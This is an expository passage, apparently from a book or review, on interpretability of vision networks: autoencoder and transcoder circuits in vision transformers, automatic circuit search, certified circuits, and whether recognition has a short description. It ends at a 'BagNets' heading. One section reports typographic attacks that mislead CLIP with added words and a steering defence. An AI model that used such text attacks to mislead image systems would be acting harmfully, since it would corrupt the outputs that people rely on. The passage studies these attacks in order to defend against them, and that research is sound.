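*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS, 2025) applies sparse autoencoders to three vision transformers: CLIP, DINOv2, which learned from unlabeled images, and one trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The researchers trained one autoencoder per layer on the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. They examined 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all.

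The researchers first checked that the features are easier to interpret than single units. They mixed pictures of what excites each feature with pictures of what excites each unit, and rated every sample as interpretable, not interpretable or "maybe" without knowing which kind it was. Sixteen people with no background in the field did the same. Both groups rated the features higher at every layer. Scores were lowest in the middle layers, where some features responded to things like the narrow space between two objects or a vanishing point.

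Features in the early layers respond to small patterns within a patch. One detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits inside a single patch and isn't split by the patch grid. Features in later layers depend on more of the picture, and one in layer 5 responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

In the second layer, the researchers found two kinds of feature that allow a comparison with other networks. Curve detectors each respond most strongly to one angle, and together they cover all angles. Position detectors respond to a certain row, column or patch whatever the picture shows. InceptionV1 doesn't need position detectors to arrange parts, because its grids of weights already specify where one thing lies relative to another. A transformer compares patches by their contents, so those contents must include information about position.

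### The residual replacement model

To find out how the features build on one another, the researchers replace the running total at each layer with its autoencoder features, plus an error term for whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. They then estimate how much each feature affects the network's answer through each feature in the next layer. For an earlier feature u and a later feature d, the importance of the link is

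I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

where m is the score for the correct category minus the average score for all categories, and u′ is the median value of u over the collection of images. If u is 0.8 and its median is 0, each unit of u adds 0.5 to d, and each unit of d adds 2 to the score, then the importance is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8.

The method builds the circuit for a picture by starting at the last layer with the few features that matter most to the score. It then works back one layer at a time to the first, choosing the features with the strongest links to those already selected. It skips the details of attention and averages each feature over all the patches in the picture. This makes the calculation about 200 times faster, so one picture takes a few seconds.

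For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit with three features per layer consists mainly of features for green up to layer 5. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6 and become features for round fruit by layer 8. A feature that responds only to Granny Smiths appears in layer 9 and continues to the last layer, where it contributes most of the evidence for the answer.

This resembles an explanation in terms of "green" and "round", but many of the links reflect very little computation. At most steps, the strongest links join features with nearly the same direction, such as one green feature and the next, as one would expect if the running total simply carries the signal forward. The step from layer 8 to layer 9, where the Granny Smith feature first appears, is one of three exceptions. It most needs explaining, but the error term, which covers what the named features leave out,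 seems to play a part in it.

The curve circuit is more convincing because it can be compared with one that people already understand. In the circuit found with this method for a layer 3 detector of upward arches, colour contrasts combine into a line detector, lines into a simple curve detector, and lines and curves into the arch detector. InceptionV1 builds its curves in much the same order, although the two networks have very different designs. Another circuit, for a feature that responds to the left side of objects, begins with detectors of particular positions, which combine into detectors of wider areas. It also includes an error term.

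### How well the circuits account for the answers

The researchers judged the circuits on 1,500 photographs from ImageNet. Their main measure is faithfulness:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m(G) is the score with every feature in place, m(∅) is the score with every feature set to its median, and m(C) is the score when only the circuit's features keep their values. If these are 10, 2 and 9, faithfulness is 7/8, or 87.5%. They also measured the share of the score lost when they removed the circuit, and how much a circuit's later features fell when they removed the earlier ones.

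| Measure | Classifier | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, feature circuits | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Faithfulness, circuits of single units | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Faithfulness, random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Score lost on removal, feature circuits | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Score lost on removal, random features | 78.1% | 90.1% | 84.4% |
| Fall in later features, feature circuits | 54.5% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
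| Fall in later features, random features | 35.6% | 33.9% | 31.1% |

The faithfulness scores are the most impressive result, and the comparison with single units supports labeling directions instead. Removing features is a much weaker test, because removing random ones also destroys most of the score. The figures for later features show that the links are real, though random features produce well over half of that effect.

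Each of these percentages combines the results for circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them, so none applies to the three-feature diagrams. The Granny Smith diagram is easy to read but has no faithfulness score of its own. A circuit with hundreds of features per layer might be very faithful but too long to read.

An experiment with freight cars tests a small diagram more directly. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti. In the circuit for one photograph, the "freight car" feature drew on three earlier features, for graffiti, containers and wheels. The researchers found similar misleading features in six other categories, each from the circuit of a single picture, and removed them. The network's accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. Its ability to distinguish pictures of the real object from pictures that show only the misleading content, such as a wall with graffiti,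 rose from an AUC of 0.854 to 0.904. The diagrams had therefore identified features that affect how the network handles other pictures too. A method that analyses all the training pictures in a category reached 0.917.

The freight-car diagram gives less detail than the account of the car unit in InceptionV1. It lists wheels among the parts but does not show that they belong at the bottom. Because the method averaged over the patches, a photograph of a freight car and a photograph of a pile of its parts might produce the same diagram.

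### Links that hold for more than one picture

The importance of a link varies between pictures because the derivative ∂d/∂u varies. Attention changes with the input, and a ReLU passes a signal for some inputs and blocks it for others. The usual way to handle this, described in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), is to freeze attention and the other nonlinear steps at their values for one input. The network then behaves like a sum of simple contributions, but only for inputs close to that one.

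Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, raise this objection to autoencoder circuits. They use transcoders, which are trained to predict the output of a network block from its input as a sum of a few features, whereas an autoencoder only reconstructs the activations at one point. A transcoder's weights stay the same for every picture, so they could in principle show a rule. But attention between the blocks still varies, and Ding and colleagues trace a separate circuit for each picture and average over patches.

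Researchers studied how CLIP and DINO networks recognise abstract ideas that no photograph can show directly. They collected about 270,000 icons for 1,355 such ideas. The circuits they found detect colours and simple shapes first, then objects, and then the abstract idea. Recognising an icon for "angry", for example, may depend on features for fire and a face. The networks process icons that contain written words by a different route. Interventions on the intermediate features indicated that the networks use them.

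The labels are less certain than the order of the steps. A language model listed what each icon shows, and a feature can receive only labels from that list. A feature that responds to both red and circles gets the label "red" in any icon without a circle. This gives a tidy diagram of a polysemantic feature, but a feature that responds to something missing from the list will still get the label of something that often appears with it.

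Transcoders can also draw on several layers at once. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, replaced blocks of CLIP with transcoders of this type. The transcoders imitated the blocks closely overall, but least well in the later middle layers. In an analysis of the final representation, the contributions of four of the twelve layers were enough to recover the original accuracy. This shows which layers matter most, but it does not identify the features or the rule that combines them.

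### Why language is easier

Researchers developed most of these methods on language models. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* gives three reasons why the methods are harder to apply to images.

The researchers often saw an obvious pattern in the patches that excite a feature but could not describe it briefly, so they use pictures to explain some features. This works for someone looking at the diagram, but people can interpret a row of similar patches differently. A readable principle has to state its quantities exactly enough for someone else to measure them.

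A picture also has far more parts than the sentences in most circuit studies, which are only a few words long. With 200 patches, each pair of features has 40,000 possible interactions between patches. Averaging over the patches avoids having to study each one separately. The researchers expect many of these interactions to be redundant because neighbouring patches often look alike, but they acknowledge that some may be important.

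The third difficulty is the lack of ready-made tasks. Studies of language models usually start from a narrow task, such as making a verb agree with its subject. A researcher can change "key" to "keys", leave the rest of the sentence alone, and look for the part of the network that turns "is" into "are". No equally clean change removes a bird from a picture and leaves the rest the same. Categories are a poor substitute, because two photographs of the same category may depend on different pathways, and an average of the circuits for a category might describe none of them. The circuits for such pairs did become more alike in the later layers, which suggests that different early features can lead to the same answer.

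### Telling the blue-bird mechanisms apart

The residual replacement model can also explain a feature, instead of a category, if m is the output of that feature. The blue-bird researcher could apply it to her detector, using a photograph of a blue jay on grass. Suppose the network has clean features for concepts such as blue and birds, each with a median of zero.

The diagram would have links from "blue" and "bird", each with an importance of 1. These would be the same under mechanism A, which requires blue and a bird in the same place, and mechanism B, which requires them anywhere in the picture. Averaging over patches removes any remaining trace of the difference, because a picture of a blue jay and a picture of a sparrow beside a blue car can have equal average amounts of blue and of bird.

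She could learn more from a convolutional network like InceptionV1, where the weights are arranged by position in grids. If the grids for blue and bird matched, that would be evidence for A, just as the grids of the head-with-neck units show that the head must be on one side. In a transformer, she would have to trace individual patches or show the detector a sparrow beside a blue car.

The diagram also does not show that A is an AND. A detector that adds blue to bird, and so responds to either one alone, would have the same links for the jay. A small increase in blue raises both detectors by the same amount, and both have links of importance 1. A's two links add up to 2, but its output is only 1 because its formula includes a −1, which makes blue and bird both necessary. The −1 belongs to a term that the researchers leave out of their main analysis and describe as reflecting interactions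 between features.

C and D are easier to recognise, as long as the labels are right. D would have one link, from a feature for the texture of blue feathers. The patches that activate this feature might show feathers but no outline of a bird, and someone who labelled the feature "blue bird" too quickly would miss this. C, which compares the picture with three stored species, would have a link from a blue-jay feature. Each diagram describes one picture, so the other two species would not appear until she tried photographs of a bluebird and an indigo bunting. If the network spread the three patterns over many features, she would probably see many weak links and no species.

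Circuit diagrams can also leave out subtraction. The detector described earlier starts from birds of any colour and subtracts a signal for the absence of blue. In a close-up of a blue jay, this signal is 0. Ding and colleagues calculate a link's importance by multiplying the value of the earlier feature by its effect on the later one, which gives 0 × −1 = 0, so their diagram would contain only "bird". They also discard links with a negative contribution, so the inhibition between left-facing and right-facing dog heads would disappear too. The residual replacement model compares the signal with its median. If most pictures contain little blue and the median is 1, the link has an importance of (0 − 1) × −1 = 1, and blue appears in the diagram as a reason for the response.

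## Circuits found automatically and what they leave unexplained

The car circuit that Olah and colleagues drew from InceptionV1 includes only three of the car unit's many input connections, those from detectors of windows, wheels and car bodies. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) ask what justifies leaving out the others, and how much of the unit's behaviour the three would preserve on their own. The same question applies to the curve and dog-head circuits, because people chose which weights to read. An automatic search instead measures which connections would change the behaviour the researcher wants to explain if they were removed, then keeps those and removes the rest.

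### The smallest subgraph that keeps a behaviour

Researchers developed this approach mainly on language models. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that goes through a network's connections and removes those with little effect on the output. Conmy and colleagues tested it on a small language model, GPT-2 Small, with a task that calls for a number greater than the one given. The algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and they report that earlier researchers had found all of these by hand. Such searches have since become routine, and one software library, *CircuitKIT* (2026), offers thirteen algorithms for finding circuits.

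These algorithms treat the network as a graph. Its nodes are components, such as units or whole blocks of units, and its edges are the connections that carry the output of one component to a later one. If E is the full set of edges, a circuit is a subset E_C. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, call a circuit faithful for a task T if

M_T(E) − M_T(E_C) ≤ ε

where M_T measures performance on the task and ε is the largest acceptable loss. Suppose a network recognises 95% of zebra photographs and a circuit on its own recognises 93%. The loss is 0.02, so the circuit is faithful if ε is 0.05 but not if ε is 0.01.

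The full network trivially meets this condition, so the researcher wants the smallest circuit that does. She can't find it by trying every subset of edges, because even 100 edges have about 10³⁰ subsets. The algorithms instead estimate how much each edge matters, and they may miss the smallest circuit.

The condition also limits only how far the circuit's performance can fall below the network's. If the network recognises 60% of a set of photographs and the circuit recognises 95%, the difference is −0.35 and the circuit passes, although it does not behave like the network.

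### Pruning a network down to one feature

Hamblin and colleagues looked for the circuit behind a single feature of a convolutional network. They removed whole grids of weights and gave every grid a score:

S = average of |a · ∂f/∂a|

Here a is what the grid contributes to the later unit at one position, ∂f/∂a is how strongly the feature f depends on that contribution, and the average is over positions. A grid with a contribution of 2 and a derivative of 0.1 gives 0.2, while one with a contribution of 0.5 and a derivative of 3 gives 1.5, so the second grid matters more. The researchers added up the scores over many images, kept the grids with the highest totals, and set the rest to zero without retraining the network.

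They then measured the correlation between the feature's original outputs and the circuit's outputs on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. For 60 units in each of several networks, including AlexNet and InceptionV1, circuits chosen this way preserved the outputs better than circuits made of the largest weights. Features differed widely in how much pruning they tolerated. In a version of AlexNet trained to rely on fewer connections, each of 896 features kept a correlation above 0.99 when half of its grids were removed. When more were removed, some features deteriorated quickly, while a few were still preserved with only 0.1% of their grids.

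One of the best results is for a unit in AlexNet's third convolutional layer, conv3:56, where the search reduced the 12,864 grids behind the unit to 13, few enough to draw the whole circuit back to the pixels. By following the strongest connections, the researchers concluded that the unit mainly checks for a magenta dot to the right of the centre of its window, although the feature visualization of the original unit suggests something much more complex. This account comes close to a readable principle, and it could be tested with drawn dots of different colours in different places. But people had to work out the description from the diagram themselves, which they could do because the unit is near the pixels and needs so few connections.

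Pruning can also show whether a polysemantic unit uses one computation or several. A unit in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. If the two share some visual trait that people overlook, a circuit that preserves the response to one should preserve the response to the other. Hamblin and colleagues pruned once for terriers and once for cylinders. At some sizes, each circuit preserved the response to the images it was pruned for but not to the others. The two circuits had similar first layers but diverged after that. When the researchers split the same images at random into two mixed halves and pruned for each half, the circuits were nearly the same. The unit therefore appears to combine two separate computations.

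They also analyzed a detector of concentric circles. A circuit pruned to preserve the response to one arc still responded to larger and smaller arcs at the same angle, but no longer to arcs at other angles. Circuits for two different angles shared less than a tenth of their grids. Right-angled corners inhibited the detector, again through different grids for different angles. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 work similarly.

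A circuit can have a high correlation on ordinary photographs and still lack part of the detector's method. Suppose the blue-bird detector subtracts a signal for brown. Few of the 2,000 photographs would show a bird that is both blue and brown, so a circuit without the subtraction could have almost the same correlation as one with it.

### Circuits for visual concepts

The search can also start from photographs of a concept instead of a chosen unit. In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) score each pair of units in neighbouring layers by multiplying the earlier unit's activation by its effect on the later unit's output. They average the scores over the photographs, keep the k units per layer with the highest totals, and sweep back and forth through the layers until the selection stops changing.

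With 100 photographs of cars and k = 5, the method recovered all four units of the hand-drawn car circuit in InceptionV1. It also found other units in the same layers that respond to cars, so the hand-drawn circuit was correct but incomplete.

To test whether such circuits affect the network's answers, the researchers made 20 new categories with known parts by pasting together pictures from pairs of ImageNet categories, such as a sports car and a loafer. They retrained InceptionV1 on these categories, cut the circuit for sports cars, and showed the network pictures of a sports car with a loafer. The network gave roughly equal probability to all the categories that included a loafer. The circuit had carried the information about the sports car, and the network could still recognise the loafer without it.

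In the same experiment, cutting units selected for their large weights had hardly any effect, like cutting units chosen at random. Large weights alone may therefore be a poor guide to which units matter in a network. This is less of a problem for the hand-drawn car circuit, because Olah and colleagues started from a known car detector and checked what its inputs respond to.

However, the automatic circuit contains less information than the hand-drawn one about how the detector works. Rajaram and colleagues select units by a total score, which can identify a wheel detector as important without showing that the wheels must be below the windows. Negative scores also lower a unit's total, so their method tends to leave out inhibition.

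Such a circuit can still be useful. CLIP often misreads a photograph of a traffic light if someone adds text naming the opposite colour. Rajaram and colleagues found the units that detect the text and removed them, affecting 6% of the connections in one layer. Accuracy on these photographs rose from 3% to 87%. The researchers needed to know which units handle text, but not how those units recognise it.

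### Painting the object out

Żukowska and colleagues adapted the search over edges to vision transformers and called their method Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery). Each layer of a vision transformer has several attention operations side by side, called heads, followed by a block of ordinary units, called an MLP block. Vi-CD treats each head and each MLP block as a node. Each node adds its output to the running total, and an edge carries that output to a later node.

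For a category such as "zebra", the method works as follows:

1. It takes 128 photographs that the network classifies correctly, and a second version of each in which software has cut out the zebra and filled the gap with plausible background.
2. It runs both versions through the network and records what every node contributes.
3. It selects one edge and replaces the contribution from the original photograph with the one from the painted-out version. This is activation patching.
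4. If the network's score for "zebra" relative to other categories hardly falls, the replacement stays and the edge is no longer part of the circuit. Otherwise the method restores the original contribution.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for the other edges, and then measures how many of the photographs the network still classifies correctly.

During the search, the input to a node v is

in(v) = Σ_u [i_uv · r_u(x) + (1 − i_uv) · r_u(x̃)]

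where r_u(x) is the contribution of an earlier node u for the original photograph, r_u(x̃) is its contribution for the painted-out one, and i_uv is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 otherwise. Suppose one head contributes 3 for the original and 1 for the painted-out version, while another contributes 2 and 1.8. The full input is 5. Patching the edge from the first head lowers it to 1 + 2 = 3, and patching the edge from the second lowers it only to 3 + 1.8 = 4.8. If the loss of 0.2 barely affects the final score, the method drops the second edge.

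To reduce the number of edges, Żukowska and colleagues treat the heads in each layer as if they shared one input. ViT-B, a standard vision transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, then has about 2,000 edges. The circuits Vi-CD found in it kept near-perfect accuracy on their own categories with under 10% of the edges, or fewer than about 200. Competing methods use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, which Atkinson and Prakash (2024), in *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe as a faster alternative to patching itself. Vi-CD's extra calculation clearly helped, since its circuits were about ten times smaller than equally accurate circuits from the best competing method.

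The circuits for related categories also overlapped more than those for unrelated ones. The circuits for two breeds of corgi shared many edges, and the circuit for "revolver" was most like those for rifles. This makes it less likely that the searches selected edges arbitrarily.

The figure of under 10% needs careful interpretation because the other edges still carry what the network computes from the painted-out photograph, including the savannah behind the zebra. The circuit is therefore enough to supply the information about the zebra when the rest of the network has already processed the background. Setting the other edges to zero would be a harder test of whether the circuit can recognise a zebra by itself.

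### Steering against misleading text

Żukowska and colleagues also looked for the edges that let written words mislead OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. They reversed the usual comparison, so that the original was a photograph with a misleading word on it and the altered version was the same photograph without the word. For each component in the resulting circuit, they calculated v, the average difference that the text made to its output. They then removed part of this difference from the output h whenever the network classified a picture:

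h′ = h − α · ReLU(c) · v, where c = (h · v) / |v|²

The number α sets the strength of the correction, and the ReLU ensures that the correction applies only when h points in the direction associated with text. This is called steering. The results are averages over 13 words that made effective attacks:

| Added text | Successful attacks, before and after | Accuracy without added text, before and after |
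|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1%, 2.8% | 57.0%, 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4%, 1.6% | 57.1%, 55.7% |
| Words around the border | 39.5%, 3.1% | 57.1%, 49.9% |

The researchers chose the strength of the correction to reduce successful attacks by 90%, so the effect on the network's general performance is more informative than the size of that reduction. For the first two kinds of text, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by less than 1.5 percentage points. Steering the same number of edges outside the circuit did not reduce the attacks until it had badly damaged the network's general performance. The circuit therefore includes a route that the misleading text actually takes through the network.

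A second experiment gave a less clear result. CLIP sometimes matches harmless photographs to captions with added words for weapons. Steering the circuits for three kinds of gun reduced these mismatches from 11.7% to about 5%, but steering random edges also reduced them to about 9%, a drop about 40% as large.

Even the success against misleading text does not explain how OpenCLIP reads. The direction v comes from comparing outputs with and without text, which does not require knowing how the network recognises letters or turns a word into a category.

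### What a single node contains

The nodes in these circuits are very large. ViT-B represents each patch by 768 numbers. An MLP block expands these to 3,072 numbers and then reduces them back to 768, which takes 2 × 768 × 3,072 = 4,718,592 weights. The attention heads in the same layer use another 4 × 768 × 768 = 2,359,296 weights, or about 197,000 per head. The whole layer has about 7.1 million parameters. One MLP block has more than 90 times as many weights as the entire curve circuit in InceptionV1.

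An edge between two MLP blocks shows that the later block uses something from the earlier one. In a zebra circuit, this could be stripes, the outline of a horse, or several features at once. Vi-CD shows where information flows but does not name these quantities or the rule that combines them, so its circuits fail the first two tests for a readable principle. Żukowska and colleagues propose looking inside the edges for the units that carry the most interpretable information.

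The choice of altered picture can make the edges more informative. The blue-bird researcher could run the search on her detector's output instead of a category score. Painting a blue jay out of a photograph would remove both the blue and the bird, so the search would keep the edges for both without distinguishing them. If she recoloured the jay brown instead, the bird would be present in both versions, and the search would pick out edges that depend on colour. If she replaced the jay with a blue ball of about the same size, the search would pick out edges that depend on the bird.

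She might find, by comparing these two circuits, that both signals enter the same MLP block. That would narrow her search for the rule to one of the network's 12 layers. She would still have to examine the block's 4.7 million weights to learn whether it requires both signals, adds them, or subtracts a signal for the absence of blue.

### Different circuits for the same category

Vi-CD does not find the same circuit every time. Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search 20 times for each category, with a new sample of 128 photographs each time, and measured how far each pair of circuits overlapped. They used the Jaccard score, which divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one:

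J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The scores were between 0.6 and 0.8. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share s of them, their score is s / (200 − s). A score of 0.7 means they share about 82 edges, and each has about 18 that the other lacks. A score of 0.6 would mean 75 shared edges, and a score of 0.8 about 89.

Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy in the network. For example, two heads might both send a signal for stripes to a later block that needs only one. When the search removes the first head's edge, the second head still supplies the signal and the score barely changes. The second edge is then essential, so the search keeps it. If the search tested the second edge first, it would keep the first one instead. Both circuits would be faithful, but neither would show that the network has two routes. On this view, researchers should expect a range of plausible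 circuits for a category rather than a single correct one.

Alternatively, each circuit may partly reflect the photographs used to find it. Many edges may have effects close to the threshold, so a different sample would move some of them across it. Żukowska and colleagues note that small differences early in a search can grow, because each removal changes the network in which the search tests the next edge. Their measurements also support this explanation, since overlap rose steadily as they increased the sample from 8 photographs to 128. Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, whereas redundant routes would exist at any sample size.

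Both explanations may be partly right. One could separate them by repeating the search, first with the same photographs but testing the edges in different orders, then with the same order but different photographs. Redundancy also predicts that, in the full network, cutting either the edges found only in circuit A or those found only in circuit B should do little harm, but cutting both sets should lower accuracy sharply.

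A substantial core of edges, 34.5% when pooled across categories, appeared in at least 90% of the searches for the same category. Edges from attention heads were much less stable, and most appeared in fewer than half of the searches. This is a problem for an account of where information flows, because the heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information between patches.

### Circuits with a stability guarantee

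In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) deal with unstable searches by keeping only the components that nearly every search selects. Their method can be added to many existing search algorithms. In their main image experiments, they start with 50 photographs of a category, delete each with probability 0.6, and run the search on the 20 or so that remain. They do this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if the results show, with high statistical confidence, that the search selects it more than 95% of the time. If the search neither selects nor rejects it that consistently, the method counts it as undecided and leaves it out.

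The guarantee follows from the deletions. Suppose someone swaps one of the 50 photographs for another. The method deletes that photograph in 60% of the random samples, so the swap can affect only the other 40%. A component that the search selected at least 95% of the time must therefore keep at least 95% − 40% = 55% of the votes, which is a majority.

The same reasoning gives the number of changes r that the circuit can withstand:

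r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

Here τ is the required share of votes, p is the probability of deletion, and the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17 before rounding, so the guarantee covers one added, deleted or replaced photograph. The proof shows that the majority stays on the same side. The vote could still fall below 95%, and a new run could then count the component as undecided.

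Extending the guarantee to more changes requires deleting more photographs. With p = 0.99, the guarantee covers 59 changes, but a sample of 50 photographs would shrink to 0.5 on average. Anani and colleagues found that this setting worked well when they started with 1,000 photographs.

In practice the certified circuits were more stable than the guarantee requires. Across 40 repetitions with different random deletions, the average overlap between circuits for the same category was 0.973. The certified circuits were also smaller than ordinary circuits and scored higher. In ResNet-101, a convolutional network, the best ordinary circuits kept 70% of the channels in each layer and recognised 83% of the photographs of their category. The best certified circuits kept 34% and recognised 95%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because image classifiers get them wrong, the ordinary circuits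 scored 60% and the certified circuits 94%. The gains were much smaller in a vision transformer, at most about two percentage points.

Anani and colleagues attribute the improvement to the removal of misleading features. In the circuit for digital watches, the undecided channels mostly responded to things that often appear with a watch, such as hands and wrists, while the certified channels responded to dials and watch faces. The voting could plausibly remove such misleading features, since deleting photographs changes how often wrists appear in the sample.

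But the circuits' high scores may come from the way they were tested. Researchers tested each circuit only on photographs assigned to its own category, so a circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Removing channels that provide evidence for other animals could therefore raise the score without improving the recognition of crocodiles. This may be why the circuits did far better than the full network, which recognised only 78% of the ImageNet photographs and 7% of those in ImageNet-A.

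The results on ImageNet-O make this concern more serious. The certified circuits scored 98% on it, although Anani and colleagues describe it as a collection of objects that belong to none of ImageNet's categories. Since no category is correct for these pictures, a high score can't show that a circuit recognised the object. Testing the crocodile circuit on pictures without crocodiles, such as pictures of lizards or logs, would reveal how often it gives the wrong answer.

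Żukowska and colleagues also scored Vi-CD's category circuits on photographs of the target category, so the same objection applies. They partly address it by merging the circuits for two categories and testing the result on pictures of both. The merged circuits could tell the two categories apart without further training, which a circuit that always gave the same answer could not do.

A stable circuit may also contain a misleading feature if that feature appears in every photograph. If all 50 pictures of digital watches included a wrist, every picture left after deleting some would still show one. The search could then select the wrist channels every time, and the method would certify them. Anani and colleagues warn that people might mistake certified circuits for complete accounts of a model's behaviour, and that the guarantee depends on the chosen photographs.

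A stable circuit can still be long. Anani and colleagues searched among 3,840 channels in ResNet-101, so a circuit that keeps 34% of them has roughly 1,300. With a certified list of that length for the blue-bird detector, the researcher would know which channels the search reliably selects, but she would still need to label them and work out how their outputs combine.

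## Whether recognising a natural category has a short description

A list of 1,300 channels may be long because the search for it was crude, or because recognising a digital watch depends on that many things. Better methods would shorten the list only in the first case. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that there may be no short description of how a trained network recognises everyday objects. They note that the code that defines and trains such a network takes fewer than 100 lines, and students learn to understand it in a course. But the trained network has millions of weights, and anyone who wants to say how it tells a cat from a dog can do little more than point to them.

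### The argument from compression

Their argument has four premises:

1. Understanding a network requires a compact description of it. A useful one would let a programmer write a working network directly, without training.
2. Most of the information in the trained weights comes from the world, through the training examples.
3. The world is full of particular facts that do not follow from any shorter rule.
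4. A description that leaves out most of these facts gives a network that performs badly.

If all four are true, no description of a good recogniser can be both short and complete. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, at least for now, researchers understand networks best through their architecture, training goal and learning rule, all of which can be described briefly.

The second premise is the safest. The same code produces a bird recogniser from photographs of birds and a car recogniser from photographs of cars, so the difference between the two must come from the photographs.

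Lillicrap and Kording use balloons as their example for the third premise. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. Nobody could derive these facts from a principle. But a balloon detector needs only the facts that affect how balloons look in photographs, and some of those follow from short rules. For instance, the outline of a round balloon is a closed curve, and the tangent rule covers curves at every angle.

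Bird species are a better example of facts that are hard to compress. Suppose a field guide gives one of eight colours for each of 15 body parts in 200 species. Each colour takes 3 bits to record, so the guide contains 200 × 15 × 3 = 9,000 bits, or about 1,100 bytes. If the colours were independent, no shorter guide could contain the same facts. Related species often look alike, so a real guide could be somewhat shorter, but no single sentence would let a reader work out the colour of every part.

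The fourth premise is supported partly by examples from games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a compact way to judge a position in the board game Go. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that Go needs a very large number of rules, and that any small set of them leaves out much of the skill. They attribute this at least partly to the number of possible games, about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ even counting only the plausible ones.

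The number of cases a rule covers is a poor guide to the rule's length. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. With 20 heaps of up to 1,000 objects, there are about 10⁶⁰ positions. The winning method still fits in a sentence: a player writes the heap sizes in binary and always leaves an even number of 1s in every column. Go may well have no short winning method, but the number of possible games does not show this. Nor does the enormous number of possible bird photographs show that bird recognition has no short method.

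### From "not yet compressed" to "not compressible"

Lillicrap and Kording also cite attempts to shrink trained networks. At the time, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people still could not read the compressed versions. Even small networks that recognise handwritten digits had not become readable.

These results show what particular methods achieved by 2019. A method's failure to find a short description doesn't prove that there isn't one, because the method may not detect the relevant kind of pattern. For example, general-purpose compression software can't shrink a million digits of π much below about 415 kilobytes, but a program of a few lines can print them all. Mathematicians define the complexity of data as the length of the shortest program that produces it, and have proved that no procedure can calculate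 this length in every case.

This gives no reason to expect a short description either. There are far fewer short programs than long strings of data, so fewer than one string in 1,000 can be compressed by more than 10 bits. Trained weights are not random strings, but nobody has shown how much of their regularity comes from simple rules and how much from a large store of facts about the training photographs.

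The figure of 100,000 can also support either side. It is far too many numbers for a person to take in, but AlexNet has 600 times as many weights, 60 million. Divided equally among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, 100,000 numbers would come to 100 per category. Categories share much of a network, so no detector has its own separate set of 100 numbers, but a researcher who wants to explain one detector may not have to explain the whole network.

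The comparison with 100 lines of training code is also uneven. The code alone does not determine the weights, which also depend on the training photographs and usually on random starting values. A full description of how the network came about would have to include all of these, and the photographs contain far more data than the weights. Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody could communicate the photographs in a way that another person would understand as a whole. The code describes how to make recognisers in general, but it does not explain how a particular one works.

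They acknowledge that they could be wrong. They write that it may eventually be possible to understand a network trained on ImageNet, and that if it is impossible, researchers may want to look for a proof.

### Descriptions that are long but readable

Lindsay expects a description shorter than the full list of weights, but it could still run to 100,000 numbers. A researcher who wants to understand the blue-bird detector needs a description that is also readable. Lindsay adds that if extensive analysis failed to find a simple account of such networks, neuroscientists should treat that failure as a relevant finding too.

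In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah questions the first premise instead. He thinks an interesting network is probably harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel. But he objects to treating the task as either trivial or impossible, and points out that nobody gives up on understanding cells because biology is difficult. He plans to understand small portions of a network rigorously and then extend that understanding.

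A long description can still be useful, as source code shows. A programmer can fix an error by reading one function and the few others it uses, without knowing the rest of the program. This works only if each part depends on few others. Suppose a network's description has 1,000 rules, each using five quantities that have their own rules. To see what one rule does and where its inputs come from, a researcher needs to read six rules, whereas she would have to read all 1,000 if every rule depended on all the others.

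Superposition could make the parts of a network hard to separate in this way. In the same talk, Olah warns that unless researchers work out how features share units, a part that seems well understood may always behave unexpectedly. The kernel's programmers also divided it into parts and named them so that other people could read it, an advantage no trained network has.

The hand-written curve detectors show that part of an image network can meet the standard set by Lillicrap and Kording, but those detectors are rotated versions of one another, so one rule covers them all. Cardinals and blue jays don't differ by a rotation, and a description of one species would not describe the other.

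### The form of a rule and its content

A rule's form is the way it combines its quantities, and its content is what those quantities are. "Compare the bird with each picture in this book and choose the closest match" has a simple form, but its content includes every picture in the book and the definition of "closest". Mechanism C, the hypothetical blue-bird detector that stores patterns for three species, also has a simple form and long content. The tangent rule for curves is short in both form and content.

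The argument from compression concerns the content of what a network has learned, such as how 200 species look. Describing that content may take many pages even if the rule for combining the evidence fits on one line. Several research teams have built image networks whose last steps people can read, and their results show how much of recognition those steps can explain.

### BagNets

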